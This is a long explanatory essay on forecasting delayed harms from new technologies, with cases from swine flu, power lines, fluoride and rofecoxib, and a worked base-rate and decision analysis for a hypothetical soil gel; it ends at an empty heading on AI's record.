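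The standard of proof is also uneven. A risk counts as real if there is a hazard and some exposure to it, but a case counts as a false positive only if there is wide agreement that the harm is absent, which toxicologists seldom reach. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

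The swine flu vaccination programme responded to a false alarm and did serious damage, though the fear behind it was reasonable. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier died. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle, and no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country.

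About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The epidemic never came. Three past epidemics had only two intervals between them, which is very little evidence that epidemics follow a cycle. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. That would have avoided most of the harm from a false alarm, but other officials feared that distributing the vaccine would then take too long.

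### The same signals in safer technologies

Several of the signals in the first table also appeared in technologies that turned out to be safe. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American law required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism was specific to rats.

Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects with radiation. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Some critics also feared that radiation would favour resistant bacteria, much as antibiotics do. Expert reviews found no evidence of this, and reported that mutant bacteria were usually less able to compete and infect. Repeated exposure probably matters too, because bacteria that survive an antibiotic can spread to another patient who takes the same drug, while those that survive on a treated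 chicken will rarely be irradiated again. By 1981 the World Health Organization considered food irradiated at ordinary doses safe to eat.

Fears about power lines have faded more slowly. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children living near power lines were more likely to have leukaemia, and suggested that magnetic fields were responsible. *A pooled analysis of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia* (2000) combined individual records from nine studies. Children in homes with average fields above 0.4 microtesla, much stronger than in most homes, had about twice the usual risk.

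According to *Risk Factors for Childhood Leukemia*, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2002. By then the risk estimates were already falling. Researchers who recalculated the combined risk after each year's new studies found that it fell from about 2 in the mid-1990s to 1.44 in 2017, though the decline could have been due to chance.

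*Pooled analysis of recent studies of magnetic fields and childhood leukemia* (2022) used four newer studies with almost 25,000 cases and found an odds ratio of 1.01, which is practically no difference. Combining three pooled analyses gave an odds ratio of 1.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.20. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation regulator, describes another analysis that found a raised risk above 0.4 microtesla, with an odds ratio of 1.37.

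In *Potential health effects of exposure to electromagnetic fields (EMF)* (2024), SCHEER, a scientific committee that advises the European Commission, called the overall evidence on childhood leukaemia weak. Studies of children gave weak to moderate support, but the evidence for any mechanism was weak, and most animal experiments used unsuitable animals. The committee found moderate evidence linking exposure at work with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, so the question of harm remains open for the most exposed group.

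Even if the effect on children is real, it would be small. If one child in 100 lives in a field that strong and the field doubles the risk, the fields account for about one case of childhood leukaemia in 100. Childhood leukaemia also appears within years of exposure, and cancer registries record it, so a large effect would very probably have shown up by now.

Forecasts of ozone loss shrank before scientists found the hole, so a shrinking estimate does not always mean a false alarm. The decline in the estimates for power lines is stronger evidence of one, because those estimates come from counts of sick children, while the ozone forecasts came from models.

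### Fluoride in drinking water

American towns began adding fluoride to drinking water in 1945 to prevent tooth decay. Like lead, fluoride is poisonous in large doses, and the body stores it in bone. At the recommended concentration, the main accepted side effect is faint marks on some children's teeth. The current dispute is about whether fluoride affects intelligence.

*Tracking 10,317 members of Wisconsin's high school class of 1957* (Brown, 2026) describes a study that followed these people to age 80. Those who grew up with fluoridated water scored no lower on IQ tests at 16 than their classmates, after allowing for family background, and their thinking was no weaker later in life. A sample that large should be enough to detect a difference of one or two IQ points. But these pupils were already five or six when the first American town added fluoride. Unless their water contained it naturally,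 they had no exposure in the womb or in infancy, when the brain may be most vulnerable.

*Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a federal judge found it more likely than not that fluoride at typical American levels posed an unreasonable risk. According to The Answer San Diego's *Federal judge overstepped in ordering regulatory review fluoride water limits*, the judge argued that people's exposure is too close to the level where the danger begins, wherever exactly that is. A US government review had linked concentrations above 1.5 milligrams per litre to lower IQ in children. American towns aim for 0.7, which leaves a roughly twofold margin, while regulators setting limits for other chemicals often want at least a tenfold one.

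An appeals court overturned the decision in May 2026, holding that the judge had wrongly taken over the presentation of evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Order to Regulate Fluoride in Water Overturned on Appeal* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes that the court did not decide whether 0.7 milligrams is risky. The Environmental Protection Agency has begun its own review of fluoride's toxicity.

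The Wisconsin results make it unlikely that fluoridation lowers schoolchildren's IQ by as many points as lead did. It would be very hard to rule out a loss of a fraction of a point, or an effect confined to exposure before birth.

### Panics over new media

People have raised alarms about so many new media that an alarm alone is poor evidence of harm. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* cites Socrates, who feared that writing would make learners forgetful, and a complaint from 1565 that printing bombarded people with information. *Social media and moral panics* mentions later fears about penny dreadfuls (cheap Victorian crime stories), pinball machines, comics and violent videos.

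If people raise the alarm about 95 of every 100 harmful media and 90 of every 100 harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06. An alarm should then raise the estimated probability of harm only from 20 to 21 per cent.

The psychologist Amy Orben calls the pattern a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", after the king in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder uphill. Parents and politicians worry about a new medium and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have carried over little theory from their work on the previous medium. Before they reach firm conclusions, another medium arrives and attention moves to it. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes Orben's complaint that psychologists have little incentive to reflect on their own part in the cycle.

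Panics about technology tend to end without an answer, for the reasons Orben gives, so researchers may never have tested a fear that people have dropped. This makes the history weaker evidence that the worry about social media is exaggerated, though people often cite it for that purpose. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less likely to believe a technology corrupts the young if they grew up with it, so an old fear may fade through familiarity alone. A forecaster should give little weight to parents' worry and much more to specific evidence, such as the experiments in which people gave up Facebook.

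Public alarm about a technology can follow events that have little to do with it. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed policy from the research group AI Impacts, includes mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in many European countries after these two events, although neither involved such crops.

### Why a fairly good signal gives mostly false alarms

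A hypothetical signal appears in 80 per cent of the technologies that later do serious harm and in 20 per cent of those that don't. If 5 per cent of technologies later do serious harm, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1,000 technologies divide as follows.

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

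Of the 230 alarms, 190 (83 per cent) are false, because harmless technologies are so much more common that a fifth of them far outnumber four-fifths of the harmful ones.

The signal is still useful, because it raises the chance of harm from 5 to 17 per cent, and its absence lowers the chance to 1.3 per cent. If a second signal of the same quality also appeared, the chance of harm would rise to 46 per cent, since 32 harmful technologies and 38 harmless ones would have both. This assumes that, among harmful technologies and among harmless ones, having one signal doesn't make the other more likely. Real signals often overlap. If a substance is known to be poisonous, workers who handle it in concentrated form will probably fall ill, so their illness adds less evidence than an independent signal would.

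Acting on alarms can be sensible even when most of them are false. Suppose 40 of the 230 alarms are true, each harmful technology would do 100 units of damage, and a precaution that prevents it costs 10. Acting on every alarm costs 2,300 units and prevents 4,000 units of damage. If the precaution costs 20, the total rises to 4,600 and acting on every alarm is no longer worthwhile. Monitoring is often cheap enough to justify after a weak signal, but a ban may not be.

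### Slower recovery before a collapse

Some systems may give a statistical warning even when nobody understands what is going wrong. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 paper by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, describes how this could work. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, then suddenly turn cloudy with algae and stay cloudy even if the fertiliser is reduced. Near such a tipping point, the processes that return the lake to its usual state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from disturbances such as storms.

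Let x be the lake's distance from its usual state, and let a be the fraction of that distance that remains a week later. Each week also brings a random disturbance, e:

*x next week = a × x this week + e*

Far from the tipping point, a might be 0.5, so that half of any disturbance disappears within a week. As the tipping point approaches, a rises towards 1. Each week's value then resembles the last more closely, because the correlation between them is a. The fluctuations also grow, since new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded:

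*variance of x = variance of e ÷ (1 − a²)*

The variance of x is 1.3 times that of the weekly disturbances when a is 0.5, 5.3 times when a is 0.9, and about 10 times when a is 0.95. A scientist could look for increases in both a and the variance without knowing anything about algae.

The method needs a long record of frequent measurements, and it gives no warning if one large shock pushes the system into a different state. It also applies only to systems that lose their ability to recover. Ozone over Antarctica fell steeply once there was enough chlorine, but it returned after each spring, so there is little reason to think the method would have predicted the ozone hole.

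Researchers had often tested early warning indicators on past collapses. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings examined the problem with this by simulating systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picking out the runs that collapsed by chance. In those runs, the usual indicators gave false warnings more often than they should have.

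A stable fish population can die out by chance only through a run of bad years. During such a run, each year's number is close to the last and far from the average, which raises both the correlation and the variance even though a has not changed. A researcher who studies only the populations that died out will therefore find many such runs and may mistake them for warnings.

The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if the accused is innocent with the chance that the accused is innocent given the evidence. Similarly, even if most collapsed systems had shown rising variance, it would not follow that most systems with rising variance will collapse. Boettiger and Hastings noted that experiments on several copies of a system avoid this bias, because researchers can also watch the copies that survive. *Late lessons* looked for warnings in histories already known to have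 ended badly, so it had no surviving copies to compare.

### Screening chemicals by their properties

Regulators can restrict a chemical because of its properties, without predicting a particular harm. At a 1990 conference, the countries around the North Sea agreed to act against substances that are "persistent, toxic, and liable to bioaccumulate" (build up in living things), even without proof that emissions were doing damage. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, sets numerical criteria for these properties.

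| Property | Threshold if a chemical has all three | Threshold if it is not known to be toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence: half-life in fresh water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Accumulation: concentration in aquatic animals compared with the water | Over 2,000 times | Over 5,000 times |
| Toxicity | Long-term effects on aquatic life at very low concentrations, or certain kinds of harm to people, such as cancer | None required |

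The last column allows for harms that nobody has thought of. If factories release two chemicals at the same rate, and one lasts ten days while the other lasts a century, the stock of the second eventually reaches 3,650 times that of the first, according to the equation used earlier for lead in the body. The second also takes far longer to disappear after the releases stop. If a persistent chemical turns out to be harmful, releasing it is therefore a larger mistake and harder to reverse, though persistence doesn't make a chemical more likely to be harmful.

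The European Environment Agency argues that screening chemicals for both persistence and accumulation in living things would make future surprises smaller. This screening would have caught PCBs, oily liquids once common in electrical equipment, which last for decades and build up in wildlife. But it would have missed CFCs, which are extremely persistent but barely toxic and hardly accumulate in animals. It would also have missed MTBE, a petrol additive that replaced lead, which persists in groundwater and spoils its taste but does not build up much in living things. In 2023 the European Union added a hazard category for chemicals that persist and move easily through water.

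Lead from exhaust never breaks down, but the REACH persistence test covers only carbon-based chemicals, so regulators have to control lead on the basis of its known toxicity. Penicillin breaks down easily, and its late harm comes from the bacteria that survive it. No such test applies to social media.

Screening for persistence alone would have caught CFCs, but in the 1930s it would have left households with the more dangerous older refrigerants. Chemists and engineers might then have had more reason to make one of those safer. Many new household refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable but breaks down in the air within weeks. Each refrigerator contains so little of it that the fire risk is low.

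## Weighing the present record against an argument that conditions will change

Suppose farmers have spread a new gel on 2 per cent of a country's farmland for six years to help the soil hold water. Yields have risen, and nobody has found any harm. A soil chemist then argues that the gel slowly breaks down into a salt, which will seep into the groundwater and make wells unsafe to drink from if farmers use the gel on a third of the land. Forecasters often have to weigh a good early record against an argument of this kind.

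A forecaster can start with how often comparable products have turned out badly, then break the argument into premises and estimate the probability of each. A good argument will also imply that certain events should happen before any harm does. The forecaster can raise or lower the forecast as people check for those events, but whether to restrict the gel is a separate decision.

### A starting figure from new medicines

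A *reference class* is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A list of famous disasters makes a poor reference class because it is incomplete. New medicines are more useful, since regulators have to approve each one and keep a record of what happens to it.

In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), Lasser, Allen and colleagues traced all 548 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1975 to 1999. By 2000, 56 of the drugs (10.2 per cent) had left the market for safety reasons or gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind of label warning, which usually concerns a risk of death or serious injury.

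Yet they put the chance of this happening to a new drug over 25 years at 20 per cent. The lower figure includes drugs from the late 1990s that had hardly had time to get into trouble. To allow for this, the researchers took the share of drugs affected in each year after approval, counting only drugs that had been on sale that long, and combined the years:

*chance of no serious action by year n = (1 − share affected in year 1) × … × (1 − share affected in year n)*

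*Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reports a 2017 study in which Downing, Shah and colleagues followed the 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They also counted safety communications, public notices about a newly identified risk. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) uses similar categories for approvals up to 2019. *How safe are new drugs?* covers Canada, and *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route.

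| Group of new drugs | Number | Outcome | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1975–1999 (Lasser and colleagues) | 548 | Boxed warning or withdrawal | 10.2% so far; 20% over 25 years |
| The same drugs | 548 | Withdrawal | 2.9% so far; 4% over 25 years |
| US, 2001–2010 (Downing and colleagues) | 222 | Boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal | 32.0% |
| The same drugs | 222 | Withdrawal | 1.4% |
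| US, 2001–2019 (Doernberg and colleagues) | 560 | Boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal | 23.2% |
| Canada, 1990–2009 | 528 | Withdrawal | 4.2% |
| US cancer drugs, faster approval, 2011–2020 | 52 | Any new safety action, including lesser warnings | 69.2% |
| The same drugs | 52 | Withdrawal | 3.8% |

Estimates of the share of new drugs that "turn out to be dangerous" range from 1 to 69 per cent, mostly depending on what counts as dangerous. Estimates based on withdrawals vary least, from 1 to 4 per cent. But *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* calls withdrawals a problematic measure, because they are rare and may depend on things other than safety. For example, a risky cancer drug may stay on sale because patients have nothing better. Boxed warnings can overstate the danger, since a drug can gain one and still do far more good than harm. According to *Safety of drugs not known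 for years, study says* (2002), the FDA thought the 2002 analysis overstated the problem.

A study that stops early will also make the typical delay before these actions look shorter than it is, because it misses the slowest harms. In the 2002 study, half of the label changes and withdrawals came within seven years of approval, and half of the withdrawals within two. Lasser's team later extended the study to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. The Hospitalist reports that half of the boxed warnings in the extended study came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, and some withdrawals came as late as 30 years after approval. The seven-year and 12-year figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes withdrawals, which tend to come sooner.

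### How rofecoxib's risk stayed hidden

These rates include only harms that somebody recognised. Merck began selling rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, as Vioxx in 1999. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo found more heart attacks and strokes among the people taking it. By then more than 80 million people had used it.

Berman (2021) points out that people are less likely to link a drug to a common event, such as a heart attack, than to a rare one. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 older patients have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises this to 1,500. A doctor with 40 patients on the drug would expect 0.6 heart attacks a year among them instead of 0.4, and could not notice the difference. If another drug raises the number of cases of liver failure from 1 to 10 per 100,000, each case is unusual enough that doctors will ask what caused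 it. The first drug harms 500 extra people per 100,000 and the second harms 9, but the second is much more likely to be withdrawn quickly. Liver damage and blood disorders led to several of the fastest withdrawals in the 2002 study.

The rheumatic diseases that rofecoxib treated themselves raise the risk of a heart attack, which gave doctors a further reason not to suspect the drug. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) examined the World Health Organization's collection of suspected drug reactions. Reports linking rofecoxib to heart attacks reached the usual threshold for a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Of the 2,422 such reports the collection eventually held, 93 per cent concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal but that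 nobody had reported at the time.

Medical records are kept whether or not anyone suspects a drug of causing harm. Patadia and colleagues found that records from several European countries showed a raised risk of heart attack among rofecoxib users as early as the third quarter of 2000. Their method did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, so some of the increase may have been spurious. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026), Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each patient's prescriptions just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's prescriptions some months earlier. In British records, this method would have revealed the risk within two years of the drug's launch. But both teams knew what they were looking for, and someone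 searching the same records in 2001 for any harm from any drug would also have found false leads.

In one of Merck's own trials in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug was responsible. But if the difference was fivefold, as one FDA scientist described it, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks to account for all of it, far more than aspirin does.

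Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials and concluded that by June 2001 the data already showed a 35 per cent higher rate of deaths and clot-related events, such as heart attacks, in people taking rofecoxib. Merck told MDedge that the analysis used flawed methods, and all of its authors were, or had been, consultants for people suing the company.

In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), Graham, the scientist at the FDA's Office of Drug Safety who described the difference as fivefold, told a Senate committee that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. That range comes from applying the risks found in two trials to everyone who took the drug. A study he had led estimated nearly 28,000, which he considered much too low. He complained that the FDA treated a drug on the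 market as safe until somebody showed with 95 per cent certainty that it was not, whereas most people would take an umbrella if the chance of rain was 80 per cent. The FDA's rule, as he described it, resembles the one Kehoe had proposed for leaded petrol.

### From medicines to a soil gel

Medicines go through trials before anyone can sell them, which keeps many dangerous ones off the market. Most other products face weaker tests, so a larger share of them may be hazardous. But a medicine has to act strongly on the body to be useful, which isn't true of most other products.

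Monitoring also affects the rate. Doctors know which patients take which drugs, and FDA staff look for problems. Doernberg and colleagues found that, among drugs that had a safety action within five years of approval, the typical wait for the first one fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years after a 2007 law strengthened the agency's powers. A product that nobody monitors may have a better record than a medicine because its harms go unrecognised.

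Medicines are also a poor guide to harms that depend on how many people use a product. A heart drug is about as dangerous to its thousandth user as to its millionth, but CFCs and antibiotics became more harmful as total use grew. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies kinds of risk that societies have found especially hard to manage, including those with a newly discovered mechanism and those that depend on how people respond to an innovation. According to the article, letting a technology spread and regulating it afterwards works only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage along the way.

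For the gel, the relevant harm is one serious enough for a government to take it off sale, so the closest match is the 4 per cent chance that a new drug will be withdrawn within 25 years. The forecaster might raise this to 5 per cent because the gel has had less testing. Anything from 2 to 10 per cent would be defensible.

Six years of use on 2 per cent of the land would have revealed some of the possible harms, such as rashes on farmers' hands, but not the slow ones. If a serious harm had a 40 per cent chance of showing by now, not having seen one lowers the forecast from 5 to about 3 per cent by Bayes' rule. The forecaster attributes one of those three percentage points to contaminated water and two to everything else.

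### Breaking the argument into premises

The chemist's argument needs a change in conditions, a mechanism and a scale, and the forecaster can give each a probability.

| Premise | Probability | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 years, farmers will use the gel on at least a third of the land | 50% | About half of similar farm products that reached 2 per cent of the land went on to reach a third |
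| The salt lasts long enough to reach the groundwater | 40% | It lasted a year in laboratory soil, but field soil contains more kinds of microbe that might break it down |
| If both are true, many wells will become unsafe | 50% | Estimates of how far rainwater would dilute the salt fall on both sides of the safe limit |

Multiplying the three gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent.

Multiplying the three estimates works only because the third assumes that the first two premises are true. If the forecaster had instead estimated separately how likely it was that many wells would become unsafe, the answer should have been about 10 per cent, because farmers might not adopt the gel and the salt might not last. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 would then count those doubts twice and give 2 per cent, a fifth of the right figure. Someone can always dismiss an argument this way, by splitting it into ten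 steps and giving each a modest probability without considering what the earlier steps imply.

Premises can also share a cause. A long drought would lead farmers to buy more gel and would leave less rainwater to dilute the salt, so the first and third premises are more likely to be true together than the forecaster might guess from considering each alone. The forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the probability of a story because it is detailed. Adding that the manufacturer will conceal the contamination may make the chemist's account more vivid, but it cannot raise the probability that the whole account is true.

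Her argument also isn't the only way the salt could do harm. Even if farmers never use the gel on a third of the land, a few dry districts might use it on nearly every field. If the chance of serious contamination in that case is 10 per cent, provided the salt lasts, this route adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, and brings the total for the salt to 12 per cent. This replaces the single percentage point that the forecaster had set aside for contaminated water. The two points for other harms remain:

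*chance of serious harm = 1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.02) = 13.8 per cent*

The forecast of about 14 per cent isn't very sensitive to the medicine figures. Doubling the allowance for other harms raises it only to 15.5 per cent. The forecast depends much more on the probability that the salt lasts. Lowering that probability from 40 per cent to 20 reduces the forecast to 8 per cent, and raising it to 60 increases the forecast to 20 per cent. Research money would therefore be best spent on finding out what happens to the salt.

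### What should happen before the harm

An *intermediate prediction* of an argument for late harm is something we should be able to observe before the harm arrives if the argument is right. If the chemist is right that the salt lasts, it should appear within three years, at levels too low to hurt anyone, in shallow test wells under the fields that farmers treated first.

Suppose a test has an 80 per cent chance of finding the salt if it lasts, and a 10 per cent chance of a positive result if it doesn't, perhaps because a fertiliser contains the same salt. Since the second premise has a probability of 40 per cent, the overall chance of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38 per cent. A positive result would raise the probability of the premise to 84 per cent and the forecast of serious harm from 14 to 27 per cent. A negative result would lower the probability of the premise to 13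 per cent and the forecast to 6 per cent.

Sales are worth watching too. The manufacturer and the chemist both expect them to grow, so growth wouldn't help show which of them is right about the salt, but it would make the chemist's first premise true. If farmers came to use the gel on a third of the land and nobody had tested the wells, the forecast should rise from 14 to about 22 per cent, even though the manufacturer could cite the sales as further proof of success. Another year without sick farmers would hardly change the forecast, because the chemist never expected any at this stage.

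The chemist should write down her predictions, with dates, before anyone looks at the wells, so that she can't make twenty and mention only the two that came true.

Suppose another critic claims that the gel will suddenly make soil barren once farmers use it on 60 per cent of the land, with nothing unusual happening before then. No observation in the meantime could change the claim's probability, so it should get only a small part of the two percentage points for other harms, unless the critic has evidence for a mechanism.

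A critic can be right about later harm even when little has appeared so far. Someone who had worked out the chemistry of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1965 would have had to predict almost no visible loss for years. But they could have tested parts of the argument in a laboratory by mixing the chlorine compounds with ice particles and measuring the gases released. An argument that predicts no early harm can often be tested step by step like this, and its proponent should be able to say which steps have passed.

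### The outside view and its critics

Some forecasters would object to letting one chemist's argument raise the estimate from 3 to 14 per cent. They prefer the *outside view*, which bases a forecast on what happened in similar cases, to the *inside view*, which works from the details of the case at hand. Kahneman and Lovallo argued in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each decision as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

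In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school course about decision-making. The team guessed it needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked a colleague how long similar projects had taken. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. In a passage published by McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the forecast based on similar projects "surely a fluke" and said it was no evidence for this method, known as the outside view. He thought the case for the outside view was more general, and that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

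In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. He found that simple statistical rules, such as extending recent trends, did better than most of the experts. In his later forecasting tournaments, the best forecasters usually started from a base rate and then adjusted it for the details. But most of the tournament questions had answers within about a year, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts of harm decades away.

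The method has also worked well for construction budgets. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people use both views with equal skill, though it may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. This limitation matters more for late harms, because there are plenty of precedents for a railway that costs twice its budget, but in 1974 no industrial product had ever damaged the ozone layer. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) adds that it is harder to choose a reference class when there are few precedents.

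Even with plenty of precedents, it isn't obvious which ones to use. The logician John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that everything belongs to many classes at once, each with its own rate. The gel, for example, is a farm product, a synthetic material and a source of salt. Downing and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other characteristics, safety events were nearly four times as frequent for new psychiatric drugs as for the comparison group. Rates also change over time. According to *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law to speed up approvals later received a new boxed warning or were withdrawn, compared with 21.2 of every 100 before it.

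A narrow class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. One compromise is to let the broad class count as a fixed number of extra cases, k:

*estimate = (harmful cases in narrow class + k × rate in broad class) ÷ (cases in narrow class + k)*

Suppose that two of the twelve earlier synthetic soil treatments had to come off the market. If the 5 per cent rate from medicines counts as 20 cases, one of them a withdrawal, the estimate is (2 + 1) ÷ (12 + 20), or about 9 per cent. This lies between the 17 per cent rate for soil treatments and the 5 per cent rate for medicines. The choice of 20 is a judgement, so the forecaster should try other values.

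In arguments, each side tends to pick the reference class that suits it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people also use "outside view" to mean deferring to a crowd, distrusting anything that sounds strange, or having a hunch that something is unlikely. The evidence in favour of reference classes doesn't automatically support these habits. If somebody says that the outside view is against the chemist, it is fair to ask which cases they counted.

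People who reason from a mechanism also tend to err by leaving out whatever they don't know about. Estimates of ozone loss rose and fell for a decade, and all of them omitted the polar clouds. But laboratory tests provide information about whether this particular salt survives in soil, which a rate based on medicines does not.

The two views are most useful for different parts of the forecast. Past farm products are a good guide to whether farmers will adopt the gel, and chemistry is a better guide to what happens to the salt. A forecaster with little confidence in the estimates for the premises could average the argument's 14 per cent with the 3 per cent from the base rate and the clean record, which gives 8.5 per cent. Forecasters have no complete list of similar past arguments from which to work out the right weights.

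### Forecasting when the past stops being a guide

Economists call regime changes *structural breaks*. In *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) and later work, Michael Clements and David Hendry found that the breaks that damage forecasts most are shifts in a variable's average level. Many economic models assume that a variable will drift back towards its old average, so their forecasts keep making the same error after the average has moved.

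Suppose unemployment has averaged 5 per cent for years, and when it moves away from that average, half the gap normally closes each year. Then an industry collapses and the average shifts to 9 per cent.

| Year after the shift | Actual rate | Model's forecast | Forecast of no change from last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 6.5% | 8% |

The model's forecast is two points too low every year until somebody changes the model. The cruder forecast is wrong by two points in the first year, one in the second and half a point in the third. It does better even though the model accurately described how unemployment had behaved before the shift.

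But neither method predicted the shift. A forecast that adapts quickly is enough if people can repair the damage once they see it. It would help much less with the gel, because by the time salt levels in ordinary wells began to rise, years' worth of salt might already be moving down through the soil.

After a break, when conditions change suddenly, a forecaster has to decide how much old data to keep. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that keeping some data from before the break can improve a forecast, because using only the new data leaves very few observations. Suppose a forecaster has sixteen yearly measurements from before a break and four from after it, and each varies randomly by about 10 units. An average of the four new ones will typically be wrong by 5 units. If the true level moved by only 3 units, an average of all twenty will typically be wrong by about 3.3, so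 the old data help. If it moved by 10, the error from using all twenty is about 8.3, so the old data make the estimate worse.

"Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks" (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) proposed that forecasters also allow for breaks that have not happened yet, based on how frequent and how large past breaks were. The method treats the periods between breaks as draws from a common source, as simpler methods treat individual years. It improved forecasts of American interest rates, which had gone through several breaks. A new technology usually has no earlier breaks to learn from, so a forecaster has to rely on an argument about what will change.

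### Deciding what to do

Whether the government should restrict the gel depends on the 14 per cent chance of serious harm, but also on how much good the gel does, how bad the harm would be, and whether people could undo it.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions about land that a developer could build on but nobody could restore. They showed that if better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has value, even for someone who doesn't particularly dislike risk. Building now gives up that value, which economists call *option value*.

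Suppose the government can either allow unrestricted sales of the gel now or keep it to its present 2 per cent of farmland for three years while scientists test the wells. Wider use would bring benefits worth 10 units over those three years and 60 units afterwards. Serious contamination would do 400 units of harm and would be irreversible once farmers had used the gel widely for three years. For simplicity, assume that the forecasts already worked out for unrestricted sales also apply if those sales start three years later.

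If the government allows sales now, the expected result is 10 + 60 − 0.14 × 400, or 14 units. This is better than a permanent ban, which yields 0 units.

If the government waits, the tests have a 38 per cent chance of finding salt. The expected harm would then be 0.27 × 400, or 108 units, which is more than the remaining benefit of 60, so the government would not allow wider use. The tests have a 62 per cent chance of finding nothing, in which case wider use is worth 60 − 0.06 × 400, or 36 units. Waiting is therefore worth 0.62 × 36, or about 22 units. That is 8 units more than immediate sales, which also look worthwhile.

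Small changes to the example can reverse the answer.

| Situation | Allow sales now | Wait three years |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 14 | 22 |
| Wider use would bring 20 units in the first three years instead of 10 | 24 | 22 |
| Nobody tests the wells | 14 | 4 |
| Stopping after three years would prevent the harm | 32 | 22 |

In the third case, the government gives up three years of benefits and learns nothing. This is a common way for a delay to fail. The American committee of 1926 asked for further study of leaded petrol, and a pause in sales without that study would have left regulators no better informed. In the last case, the government can allow sales, test the wells in the meantime and stop if they contain salt, so early use does little harm even if it proves to be a mistake.

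Sometimes people can learn whether a product is safe only by using it, and a complete ban would prevent them from finding out. The government in the example avoids this by letting farmers continue to use the product on 2 per cent of the land, the oldest treated fields, where the salt should appear first.

Delay can do irreversible harm too. If the gel would save crops in a country where people are going hungry, some of them may die during the three years of tests. Officials should weigh those deaths in the same way as the poisoned wells. They may give them too little weight, because the people who would have benefited from an earlier release are often harder to identify than the victims of a harmful product.

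## The current dispute over AI's record so far

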